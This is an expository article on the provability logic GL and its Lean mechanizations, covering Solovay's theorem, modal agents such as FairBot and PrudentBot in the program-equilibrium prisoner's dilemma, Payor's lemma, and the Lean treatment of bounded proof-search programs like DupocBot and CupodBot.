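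Completeness for finite models gives a decision procedure in principle, which is to search all models up to a certain size. Maggesi and Perini Brogi judged that this would take far too much memory, so they implemented a proof search due to Sara Negri. The search names worlds, records which are visible from which, and tries to construct a world where the formula fails. If every attempt ends in contradiction, HOL Light produces a theorem that GL proves the formula. Otherwise the prover prints the information needed to construct a countermodel. The prover comes with HOL Light, and users can call it as a tactic.

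The HOL Light prover relies on Negri's pen-and-paper proof that the search always stops. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized nearly the same method in Lean, including a proof that it terminates, but their version can't run as a tactic, so the HOL Light prover is more practical.

Another line of work concerns sequent calculi. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all formulas in Γ hold, then at least one in Δ does. The calculus for GL has the usual rules for the connectives and one rule for the box, where □Γ puts a box in front of every formula in Γ:

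> from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A.

The premise contains □A as an extra assumption, which makes the Löb axiom provable. The calculus can also include the cut rule, which lets a proof use a lemma. By the cut-elimination theorem, anything provable with cuts is also provable without them. A cut-free proof contains only subformulas of the formulas in its conclusion, so it is much easier to search for and analyse.

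Logicians argued for a long time over whether the standard procedure for removing cuts from GL proofs always terminates. They now consider the question settled, and Rajeev Goré, Revantha Ramanayake and Ian Shillito have checked one termination argument in Rocq. Saitou and Noguchi, who report this history, say mechanization helped settle the dispute, which was over ambiguous proofs on paper. As another example, they cite a group led by Hugo Férée that found a gap in the published proof of a theorem about interpolation in GL while mechanizing it. The Rocq version contains a corrected construction.

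Saitou and Noguchi's own Lean proof of cut elimination relies on finite models. Anything provable with cuts is true in all finite models, and anything true in all finite models has a proof without cuts. This shows that a proof without cuts exists but gives no procedure for transforming a proof with cuts into one without them.

Their main theorem about GL gives ten equivalent descriptions of it. These include the axioms, the sequent calculus with and without cuts, Negri's calculus, truth in all finite models, and truth at the root of every finite tree (the world from which all others are visible). Two of the ten restrict the worlds to the numbers 0 to n − 1, which is convenient for writing down a particular countermodel in Lean.

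### Solving self-referential equations

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, but the sentence is an unwieldy formula about code numbers. GL can do better. Call p *modalized* in a formula A(p) if every occurrence of p is inside a box. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that the equation p ↔ A(p) then has a solution that doesn't contain p, and that all solutions are equivalent. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean theorem, in simplified form, is:

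```lean
theorem fixpoint (hA : A.ModalizedIn p) :
  ∃ D, D.atoms ⊆ A.atoms \ {p} ∧
    (GL ⊢ A[p := D] ↔ D) ∧
    ∀ E, (GL ⊢ A[p := E] ↔ E) → (GL ⊢ D ↔ E)
```

D must use only letters of A other than p, solve the equation, and be unique.

Take p ↔ ¬□p, the equation for Gödel's sentence. One can solve it by working up the row of worlds:

| World | □p | p, which must equal ¬□p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, since no world is visible | false |
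| 1 | false, since p is false at 0 | true |
| 2 | false, since p is false at 0 | true |
| 3 and above | false, for the same reason | true |

So p is false at world 0 and true everywhere else. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same values, so it is the solution, which means Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. We can confirm this inside GL by substituting ¬□⊥ for p. The equation becomes ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, and its harder direction is the Löb axiom with A = ⊥, which is the second incompleteness theorem again.

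Henkin's equation p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤ (a tautology), since p is true at world 0 and then at every later world. The equation p ↔ (□p → q), used in the proof of Löb's theorem, has the solution □q → q.

The calculation works in any finite model because the value of A(p) at a world depends only on the values of p at the worlds visible from it. The equation therefore determines p at every world. The argument fails if p is not modalized. For example, p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and p ↔ p has many.

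The proof still needs one formula that has the right values in every model. To find it, Saitou and Noguchi use Craig interpolation, which they also proved for GL in Lean. By interpolation, if GL proves B → C, then some formula follows from B, implies C, and contains only letters common to both. Let B be "p solves the equation, and p", and let C be "if q solves the equation, then q", where q is a new letter and "solves" means that the equivalence holds at this world and all visible ones. GL proves B → C because solutions are unique. The resulting formula contains neither p nor q, and it is the D of the theorem.

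Lean can compute D from a derivation in the sequent calculus, but someone has to enter the derivation by hand because the library has no proof search.

### Solovay's theorem and conclusions about PA

A translation from GL to arithmetic assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each letter and interprets the box as the provability predicate of PA. Every GL formula then becomes a sentence of arithmetic, and different assignments give different translations.

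If GL proves a formula, PA proves all its translations, because PA satisfies the counterpart of each GL axiom and rule. The construction of the provability predicate had already established these counterparts. A GL proof that two agents cooperate therefore yields a PA proof that they cooperate.

Robert Solovay proved the other direction in 1976. If GL doesn't prove a formula, then the formula has a translation that PA doesn't prove. GL therefore captures every general principle that PA can prove about its own provability. Saitou and Noguchi had a sorry-free Lean proof of this theorem, written without AI-generated code, on 6 April 2025. To their knowledge, it was the first in any proof assistant.

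Solovay's argument takes a finite model in which A is false at the root and turns it into arithmetic. It adds a world from which all the others are visible, then defines a function that starts there and checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. When a number codes a PA proof of "this function does not end up at x", and x is visible from the function's current position, the function moves to x. The diagonal lemma lets the definition mention proofs about the function itself. Because the model is finite and has no loops, the function moves only finitely many times and ends up at some world. The argument then translates each letter p as "the function ends up at a world where p is true". PA can prove enough about the function that provability matches visibility in the model, and PA doesn't prove the resulting translation of A.

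A formula without letters has only one translation, so PA proves that translation exactly when GL proves the formula. If the formula fails at even one world, then PA doesn't prove its translation.

What an agent does depends on which sentences are true, and some true sentences are not provable in PA. The logic S adds the axioms □A → A to GL and drops the necessitation rule. By Solovay's second theorem, S proves a formula exactly when all its translations are true of the natural numbers. Saitou and Noguchi checked this too, along with a description of S in terms of models. S proves the formulas that are eventually always true along an endless row of worlds, whichever finite model the row is attached to. The truth value of a formula without letters is the one it settles on far enough up the row 0, 1, 2, ….

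The Lean version of Solovay's first theorem also covers theories that prove false statements about themselves. One example is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it proves its own inconsistency. Its provability logic is GL plus □⊥.

Saitou and Noguchi later mechanized Lev Beklemishev's classification of all the logics that describe what one theory can prove about provability in another. The author set the strategy and wrote the formal statements, and Claude filled in most of the proofs. This work and a reorganization of the library took about three weeks.

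The proofs of two results related to Solovay's theorem still contain a `sorry`. One result would show that a logic called D, which lies between GL and S, is the provability logic of a natural pair of theories. Its proof needs partial truth predicates, formulas that define truth for sentences of a fixed level of complexity. The Lean library doesn't have them yet. The other result is a uniform version of Solovay's theorem, in which one assignment of sentences to letters works for every formula. The agents below don't depend on either result, because their matches reduce to formulas without letters.

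### Modal agents

Bárász and colleagues represent an agent as a formula X of arithmetic with one free variable. When X plays against Y, the code number of Y replaces the variable, which gives the sentence [X(Y) = C]. X cooperates if that sentence is true and defects if it is false.

X is a *modal agent* if its choice against any opponent Z has a description of this form:

> PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C])

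Here φ is a GL formula in which every letter is inside a box, and Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents. The agent's action can therefore depend only on what its opponent *provably* does against it and against Y₁, …, Yₙ.

The definition also uses theories stronger than PA. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. GL can express provability in these theories as well. "PA+1 proves A", for instance, is □(¬□⊥ → A). These are the agents that matter here, where "Z cooperates" without further detail means that Z cooperates with the agent in question:

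| Agent | Cooperates if and only if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | ⊤ |
| DefectBot | never | ⊥ |
| FairBot | PA proves that Z cooperates | □[Z(FairBot) = C] |
| PrudentBot | PA proves that Z cooperates, and PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot | □[Z(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DefectBot) = C]) |

When two modal agents X and Y meet, each one's choice is given by a formula about the other's. Substituting one formula into the other gives an equivalence p ↔ A(p), where every p in A(p) is inside a box. The fixed-point theorem gives a solution for p, and applying it in the same way to any simpler agents the formulas mention removes the remaining propositional variables. Whether X cooperates with Y then depends on whether a variable-free formula such as □□⊥ is true, which is easy to evaluate.

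For this step Bárász and colleagues need a stronger form of uniqueness than the Lean theorem above provides, because that theorem compares two modal formulas and [X(Y) = C] is a sentence of arithmetic. They use a single theorem of GL: if p and p′ both solve the equation, at this world and at all visible ones, then p ↔ p′. The argument that goes up the worlds one at a time proves this theorem. PA proves all its translations, so it applies to any two sentences of arithmetic.

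A modal agent therefore can't distinguish two opponents that PA proves to behave alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with a stray comment in the code.

### FairBot and PrudentBot, world by world

The table gives the value of [X(Y) = C] at the first four worlds, with C for true and D for false. The last value in each row repeats at every later world, so it is what the agent actually does.

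| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

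In world 0, □⊥ is true, meaning PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Both agents cooperate with any opponent there. World 0 isn't the real situation, but PA can't exclude it, so PA can't prove any statement that fails there. PA+1 excludes world 0, PA+2 excludes worlds 0 and 1, and so on. A sentence in the table is therefore a theorem of PA+n exactly when it holds at world n and every world above it.

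Suppose two copies of FairBot, written differently, play each other, and let a and b be the sentences that the first and the second cooperate. Then a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. At world 0 both boxes are true, so both copies cooperate. At world 1 the only visible world is 0, where both cooperate, so both boxes are true again. The same reasoning works at each later world, so a and b are true everywhere and PA proves both.

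Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems. Bárász and colleagues note that a FairBot based on PA+1 will cooperate with one based on PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two systems contradict each other. It is enough that both contain a common system in which the argument can be carried out.

DefectBot's cooperation is ⊥, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly where □⊥ is true, which is only at world 0. In reality FairBot defects, but PA doesn't prove this because the statement fails at world 0. The proof needs PA+1, and PrudentBot's design depends on this.

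When PrudentBot plays FairBot, let a be the sentence that PrudentBot cooperates and b the sentence that FairBot cooperates. Then b ↔ □a and a ↔ □b ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬c), where c, the sentence that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, is true only at world 0. The implication ¬□⊥ → ¬c is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and at later worlds because c is false. So □(¬□⊥ → ¬c) is true everywhere and can be dropped, which leaves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. These are the same equations as for two FairBots, so both agents cooperate.

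If PrudentBot is changed to use PA for both searches, the second box becomes □¬c. Since c is true at world 0, □¬c is false at world 1 and above. The modified agent has the row C, D, D, D against FairBot, and FairBot has C, C, D, D against it, so both end up defecting. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails, and PA can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof in PA. The modified agent also defects against copies of itself, for the same reason.

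When PrudentBot plays DefectBot, the first box is □⊥, because DefectBot never cooperates, and this is true only at world 0. The second box is true at every world. PrudentBot therefore defects, and proving this again requires PA+1. As a result, c has the same values when the opponent is PrudentBot as when it is FairBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate.

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. PrudentBot also looks for a proof in PA+1 that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3 instead of FairBot's 2. Bárász and colleagues defend this with the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. One could describe the virus as "cooperating" because it hasn't mutated into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate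 in return.

### Limits of the modal framework

PrudentBot has to refer to a third party. Let X be a modal agent whose formula mentions no third parties, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates. X's formula therefore receives the same input from FairBot as from CooperateBot, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

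Bárász and colleagues assign rank 0 to agents that refer to no third parties, and rank goes up with each layer of reference to other agents. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject, defines rank as the number of nested boxes instead. FairBot has rank 0 by the first definition and 1 by the second, so a formal theorem about "agents of rank 0" could mean two different things.

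The LessWrong post *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests that every rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself and can't be exploited may be equivalent to FairBot. Under Bárász and colleagues' definition, where an agent is exploited if it cooperates with an opponent that defects, FairBot with PA+1 in place of PA is a counterexample. Its formula is □(¬□⊥ → p). It cooperates with itself at every world, and it can't be exploited because everything PA+1 proves is true. But it cooperates with an agent that cooperates exactly if PA is consistent, while the original FairBot defects against that agent.

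No modal agent is best against every opponent. If two modal agents act differently against a modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with exactly those agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

A subtler obstacle is a family of agents called WaitFairBot, indexed by K, which cooperate only if □ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is false and a further condition about proofs holds. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. For example, FairBot fails because WaitFairBot defects at world 0, so "PA proves that WaitFairBot cooperates" is false at every later world, and FairBot defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* only sketches the proof of the general claim in a footnote, because the full proof had "ballooned" the section. The claim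 would be a good target for mechanization because it is precise and has a known proof strategy, but the details are unpublished.

### Modal agents in Lean

Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that computes the outcomes of matches between modal agents and used it to check their results. Its output is good evidence about particular matches if the program is correct, but it doesn't establish general theorems, such as the one about agents without third parties.

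A. M. Berns's ModalAgents (2026), part of the Lean library *Formalized Agent Foundations*, formalizes these agents. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own. By their account, it covers the agents of the 2014 paper with unlimited provability, but has no notion of proof length, no evaluator that runs one program on another, and no agents with partial information about their opponents.

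The published Lean results about GL and PA already contain most of what a fully arithmetical treatment of FairBot and PrudentBot would need. FairBot's formula has a free variable for the opponent and must also refer to its own code. The ordinary diagonal lemma produces only sentences, which have no free variables, but Saitou and Noguchi have also proved a version that allows them. The Lean results also include the fixed-point theorem, both of Solovay's theorems and a proof that PA satisfies the GL axioms. A full treatment would still have to add the definition of a modal agent, the stronger form of uniqueness and the calculations in the table, all of which are short. The GL part is available as a separate package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*.

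### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem isn't the only route to cooperation. James Payor found a lemma that does the same job for slightly different agents, with a much simpler proof:

> If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and K, from line 1 |
| 3 | □x → x | line 2 and the assumption |
| 4 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from line 3 |
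| 5 | x | line 4 and the assumption |

The proof uses only D1 and D2. It doesn't need a self-referential sentence or D3, the condition that took so much work in arithmetic. But the lemma's assumption is stronger than □x → x, the assumption of Löb's theorem. It implies □x → x by line 3, while the converse requires the Löb axiom.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to groups. Let E be the sentence that everyone in the group cooperates, and let each member cooperate if □(□E → E) is true, which roughly means it's provable that a proof of everyone's cooperation would lead to everyone's cooperation. If all members follow this rule, then □(□E → E) → E is a theorem, so by the lemma E is too. According to the post, the proofs are about a third as long or complex as those that use Löb's theorem. That would be a practical advantage for agents with limited resources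 for proof search.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* also confirms the result using models, by showing that no model makes the cooperation claim false. The two designs are equivalent in GL because □(□E → E) and □E are equivalent there. Line 2 of the proof gives one direction of this equivalence, and the Löb axiom gives the other.

Payor's lemma shows without Löb's theorem that these agents cooperate with each other, but the proof that nobody can exploit them still depends on Löb's theorem. If one member of the group is DefectBot, then E is false, and □(□E → E) becomes □(□⊥ → ⊥), which means that PA proves its own consistency. The others defect only because this is false, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More generally, if an agent of this kind cooperates, then PA proves □E → E, and we need Löb's theorem to conclude that PA proves E and that the others cooperate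 as well.

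## Cooperation between programs with limited proof search

FairBot's proof search has no limit, so a real program that worked this way would search forever against DefectBot and never defect. A program that has to finish needs a limit k on the length of the proofs it considers, and statements about it use □ₖφ, which means "φ has a proof of length at most k", in place of □φ.

The proof-length limit k can change the outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

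A limit also rules out the modal method of calculating outcomes. In GL, whatever is provable is provably provable, and length plays no role. But proving inside the system that some k-symbol proof is correct generally takes more than k symbols. A search with limit k may therefore find a proof of φ but be unable to find one of □ₖφ. So one can't just replace □ with □ₖ in a GL derivation, or read off the outcome from a row of worlds. According to a 2021 note on *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the bounded analogues of the paper's results were unproved. A year later, Critch and colleagues still found it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to give bounded versions of all the modal agents.

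### DupocBot and CupodBot

The bounded version of FairBot is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection".

| Program | Searches for a proof, of length at most k, that | If it finds one | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot(k) | the opponent cooperates with it | C | D |
| CupodBot(k) | the opponent defects against it | D | C |

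As with FairBot, no opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements. For large k, two DupocBots cooperate with each other, while two CupodBots defect. This may be surprising, since CupodBot never exploits an opponent and so looks like the more cooperative program.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what a DupocBot would do against a copy of itself, and around 95% wrongly predicted defection. They usually reasoned that a DupocBot would have to prove that its copy proves that its copy proves, and so on, and that no such proof fits into k characters.

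### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The regress argument fails because of a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof search, due to Critch (2016). Let S be the proof system that the programs use (it has nothing to do with the modal logic S), and let φ[k] be a formula with one free variable k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

> If S proves "□ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all k > k₁", then there is a k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, φ[k] has a proof in S of length at most k.

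For two DupocBots, φ[k] is the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If φ[k] has a proof of length at most k, the search finds it and the program cooperates, so φ[k] is true. S can prove this implication for all k at once. By the theorem, a short enough proof of cooperation exists once k is large, and both copies find it. The same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two CupodBots defect.

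Critch's theorem assumes four things about S:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols.
- S allows abbreviations.
- If φ has a proof of length ℓ, then S can prove that it has one, using a proof no longer than some fixed multiple of ℓ.

The proof resembles that of Löb's theorem, except that each step has a limit on proof length. Let g(k) be a small limit, such as a power of log k.

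1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ[k] that is equivalent in S to "if ψ[k] has a proof of length at most g(k), then φ[k]".
2. Suppose ψ[k] does have a proof that short. By the last assumption, S can prove that it has one. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of φ[k], and because g(k) is so small, the total length is below k once k is large. S can prove all this, so it proves "if ψ[k] has a proof of length at most g(k), then □ₖφ[k]" for all large k.
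3. The theorem's hypothesis turns □ₖφ[k] into φ[k]. So S proves "if ψ[k] has a proof of length at most g(k), then φ[k]", which is equivalent to ψ[k]. It proves this for all large k in a single proof of fixed length.
4. Inserting a particular k adds only a small amount that grows with log k. For large k, then, ψ[k] really does have a proof of length at most g(k), and by step 2, φ[k] has one of length at most k.

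DupocBot avoids the infinite regress because the proof it finds contains one self-referential sentence and a general argument about it, rather than a chain of proofs about proofs.

Critch and colleagues also allow the box in the hypothesis to have a limit f(k) other than k, for example k/2, provided that f grows faster than log k. Their printed definition requires only that f(k) eventually exceed *some* constant multiple of log k, which is too weak. If the multiple is small enough, a proof of length f(k) is too short to contain k in binary, so no sentence that mentions k has such a proof, and the hypothesis holds trivially even when φ[k] is false. The theorem requires f(k) to eventually exceed *every* constant multiple of log k. The choice f(k) = k, used in the DupocBot argument, meets this condition.

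DupocBot cooperates with many programs besides its own copies. Roughly, it cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with every program whose cooperation is easy to verify, a property Critch calls G-fairness. DupocBot defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated for a short proof that it would.

### A concrete proof system in Lean

Critch and colleagues pose an open problem of implementing DupocBot in HOL or Coq with a heuristic proof search. They conjecture that two copies could find the proof and halt on an ordinary computer. The theorem does not depend on the order in which the programs examine proofs, so a search that happened to start with the right one would finish in a fraction of a second.

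The Lean development by Duclaux and colleagues, from November 2026, proves what the programs would do without running their searches, which are finite but far too long to run. An earlier version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs and the 45 possible pairings among them. The November version replaces Critch's assumptions with a particular proof system and proves that the theorem holds for it.

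The language of this system S is that of arithmetic plus two constants, c_C and c_D, for the two actions. Its axioms are those of PA and one more, the action axiom:

> (c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

S also includes the version of this axiom with c_C and c_D swapped. So the axioms of S imply that the actions are 0 and 1 but don't determine which is which. In the intended interpretation, cooperation is 0.

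A proof is a derivation in the sequent calculus of Saitou and Noguchi's Foundation library. It is a tree with a finite set of formulas at each node, read as "at least one of these is true". Each node adds 1 plus the number of symbols in its formulas to the length of the proof. A step that proves "there is an x such that …" by giving an example also adds the number of symbols in the example. Every symbol counts the same, so exchanging c_C and c_D throughout a proof leaves its length unchanged. Because the length counts everything written at each node, only finitely many proofs have length at most k, and one can calculate a bound that exceeds all their codes. □ₖφ is the arithmetical sentence that some number below this bound codes a proof of φ of length at most k.

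Critch's second assumption holds because S uses binary numerals. Each program gets a code number through repeated application of the pairing function ⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)² + y, which needs only addition and multiplication. A sentence can therefore refer to a program with limit k using about log k symbols, with no need for abbreviations.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker version of the last assumption. They show that the computation needed to check a proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, rather than a fixed multiple of it. This part of the work takes up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of Lean. The weaker bound is enough because step 2 of the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of that length is smaller than k once k is large enough.

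Duclaux and colleagues work in models, as Saitou and Noguchi do, and largely avoid the problem of unknown proof length by proving one statement about all k. For example, "CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k), for every k" is true in every model of S, so by the completeness theorem it has a proof of some unknown but fixed length N. Inserting a particular k lengthens the proof by an amount that grows with log k, so DupocBot finds the proof once k is large enough for it to fit within the limit. However, nobody knows how large k has to be. Arguments from soundness don't have this drawback. DupocBot defects against DefectBot at every k, because "DefectBot cooperates" is false and so has no proof of any length.

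### Programs, fuel and the trusted definitions

A program in the Lean code is a term of a type called `Prog`. DupocBot looks like this, slightly simplified:

```lean
def DupocBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .C)
    (.const .C)   -- a proof exists: cooperate
    (.const .D)   -- no proof exists: defect
```

Besides searching for proofs, a program can simulate its opponent and act on the result. A hypothesis for a search can be about what one program plays against another, whether two programs are literally identical, or whether another formula has a proof of limited length. It can also use "not" and "if … then".

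Simulation creates a technical problem because Lean accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the recursion ends. MirrorBot, one of the auxiliary programs, simulates its opponent playing against MirrorBot, so two MirrorBots would simulate each other forever. The evaluator, which determines what a program plays, therefore takes an extra number, called fuel, that limits how far the evaluation can go. A program plays an action if the evaluator produces that action with some amount of fuel. Once the evaluator has produced an action, more fuel never changes it. When the evaluator reaches a proof search, it takes one branch if a proof of length at most k exists and the other if none does.

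Each outcome then becomes a theorem in a fixed format, for example:

```lean
theorem outcome_DupocBot_vs_CupodBot :
  OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot) (some (.D, .C))
```

The word `universal` means that the result holds at every k. The alternative, `eventual`, means that it holds for all sufficiently large k.

The development has no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who accepts the Foundation library still has to check that ten definitions express what they should:

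| Definition | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | PA with the two action constants and the action axiom |
| Proof length | how to count the symbols in a derivation |
| Box | the formula for "has a proof of length at most k" |
| Program codes | which number stands for which program |
| Names of programs | the term by which a sentence refers to a program |
| Names of formulas | the term by which a sentence refers to a formula inside a box |
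| Templates | hypotheses with gaps for the two players |
| Guard | the exact sentence that a search tries to prove |
| Substitution | which players a simulated program's hypotheses refer to |
| Evaluator | what a program plays, expressed in arithmetic |

Most of these are routine details, but a mistake in any of them could change which theorem Lean has checked. For example, if the guard were wrong, the program DupocBot would search for a proof of something other than its opponent's cooperation. The names of programs also deserve a close look because they make the next result possible.

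### Why DupocBot defects against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but couldn't prove it. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged. They thought an argument from this symmetry wasn't quite valid, because the letters aren't also exchanged inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues built S so that exchanging the letters there makes no difference.

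Suppose DupocBot finds a proof, of length at most k, that CupodBot cooperates with it. Exchanging c_C and c_D everywhere in this proof gives a proof of the same length that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. CupodBot searches for such a proof, so its search also succeeds and it defects. This is a contradiction, because S has proved that CupodBot cooperates and S proves only true statements. DupocBot's search must therefore fail. CupodBot's search fails too, because the same exchange would turn its proof into the one DupocBot searches for. Both programs fall back on their default actions, which are D for DupocBot and C for CupodBot. This outcome is the same for every k.

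Exchanging c_C and c_D has to turn a valid proof into a valid proof. Logical rules don't depend on which constants occur in a formula, and the axioms of PA don't mention c_C or c_D. The action axiom becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom of S. S includes both versions because deriving one from the other would take extra symbols, and the two proofs would no longer have exactly the same length.

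The exchange also has to turn sentences about DupocBot into sentences about CupodBot. If a sentence referred to DupocBot by its code number written out in digits, exchanging c_C and c_D would leave the number as it is, and the sentence would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use a function reval(u, w, x), which takes the program with code x and replaces every action 0 in it with u and every action 1 with w. Say that DupocBot has code 100 and CupodBot has code 200 (the real numbers are much larger). Then the two names are:

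- DupocBot: reval(c_C, c_D, 100)
- CupodBot: reval(c_D, c_C, 100)

In the intended reading, c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, so the first term leaves program 100 unchanged and the second swaps its actions, giving program 200. Swapping the constants in one name produces the other. Both names start from the smaller of the two code numbers, and formulas inside a box get their names in a similar way.

The argument shows more generally that a program and its mirror image always play opposite actions against each other. It depends on the design of S. In a system that writes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, exchanging the two would break the arithmetic, and the proof would fail. The open problem allowed any proof system that meets Critch's assumptions, so strictly speaking the answer covers only S and systems with the same symmetry.

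### An "easy" example with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. They labelled the question of what DIMCID does against CooperateBot as easy and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, which never defects. If DIMCID cooperated with CooperateBot, the implication would be false and have no proof, but using this to show that DIMCID cooperates would be circular. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". A proof of p would give a proof of "p or q" in a few more steps, and DIMCID would find it and defect. So p is self-fulfilling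 in the sense of the bounded Löb theorem, and p has a short proof, whatever q is. The theorem allows limits like k/2 to leave room for the extra steps. In ordinary language, DIMCID proves that it won't cooperate, which makes any statement beginning "if I cooperate" true.

The same 2022 paper applies this kind of reasoning correctly to DIMCID against a copy of itself and against CupodBot, but makes a mistake in the case that looks too simple to need Löb's theorem. The correction also settles one of the paper's open problems by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect, because "DIMCID cooperates" is false and DupocBot can't find a proof of it.

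### Outcomes that depend on the length of consistency proofs

Some pairings remain undecided because each depends on whether one program can prove, within its search limit, that another program's search fails.

When a search with limit k fails, S can always prove that it fails, because only finitely many proofs are that short and S can rule them out one by one. But the proof of failure doesn't always fit into k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, which searches for a proof that AntiBot defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, S would have proved that AntiBot defects when it cooperates, which is impossible because S proves only true statements. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is true only because a search with limit k failed, but it has no proof of at most k symbols.

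CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k), and otherwise cooperates. Its search fails against DupocBot, which isn't CupodBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot then cooperates too only if it can find a proof of length at most k that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Such a proof has to establish that a search with limit k fails.

As in PA, proving that a sentence has no proof means proving consistency. With a limit on proof length, this connection becomes quantitative. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction". If S had a proof of a contradiction with length slightly below k, a few more steps would turn it into a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that this search fails is therefore nearly a proof of Con(n) for an n slightly below k. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise by showing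 that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S proves Con(k − O(log k)) in at most k + O(log² k) symbols.

The outcome between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot depends on whether S can prove Con(n), its own consistency up to a limit n, in about n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that decides whether about n symbols are enough. If they aren't, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates. If DupocBot finds the proof, both cooperate. Even 2n symbols would be too many, so the answer could conceivably depend on details such as how one counts symbols. The difficulty would disappear if DupocBot had a much larger limit than its opponent, since it would then have room for a proof that goes through all the short proofs one at a time.

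In the unbounded setting, PrudentBot avoids the corresponding problem by using the stronger theory PA+1, but programs with limited search can only raise the limit. Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot, which solves another open problem. Its most attractive feature is now in doubt, because it cooperates with DupocBot and its own copies if the necessary proofs of failure fit within the limit, and defects otherwise.

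The twelve programs in the main table of results form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Lean proofs establish the outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, a Lean theorem gives one outcome if a certain proof fits within the limit and another if it doesn't. The nine include another open problem from Critch and colleagues, the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's. That match has three possible outcomes, depending on whether two searches succeed.

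Duclaux and colleagues analyzed a game with eight of the programs, assuming that the doubtful searches fail. They found equilibria in which mutual cooperation has probability 1, 11/18 or 0, and all 1,000 simulated populations evolved to full cooperation. When programs have only partial information about each other, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears once the information passes a threshold, which is higher for more cautious programs.

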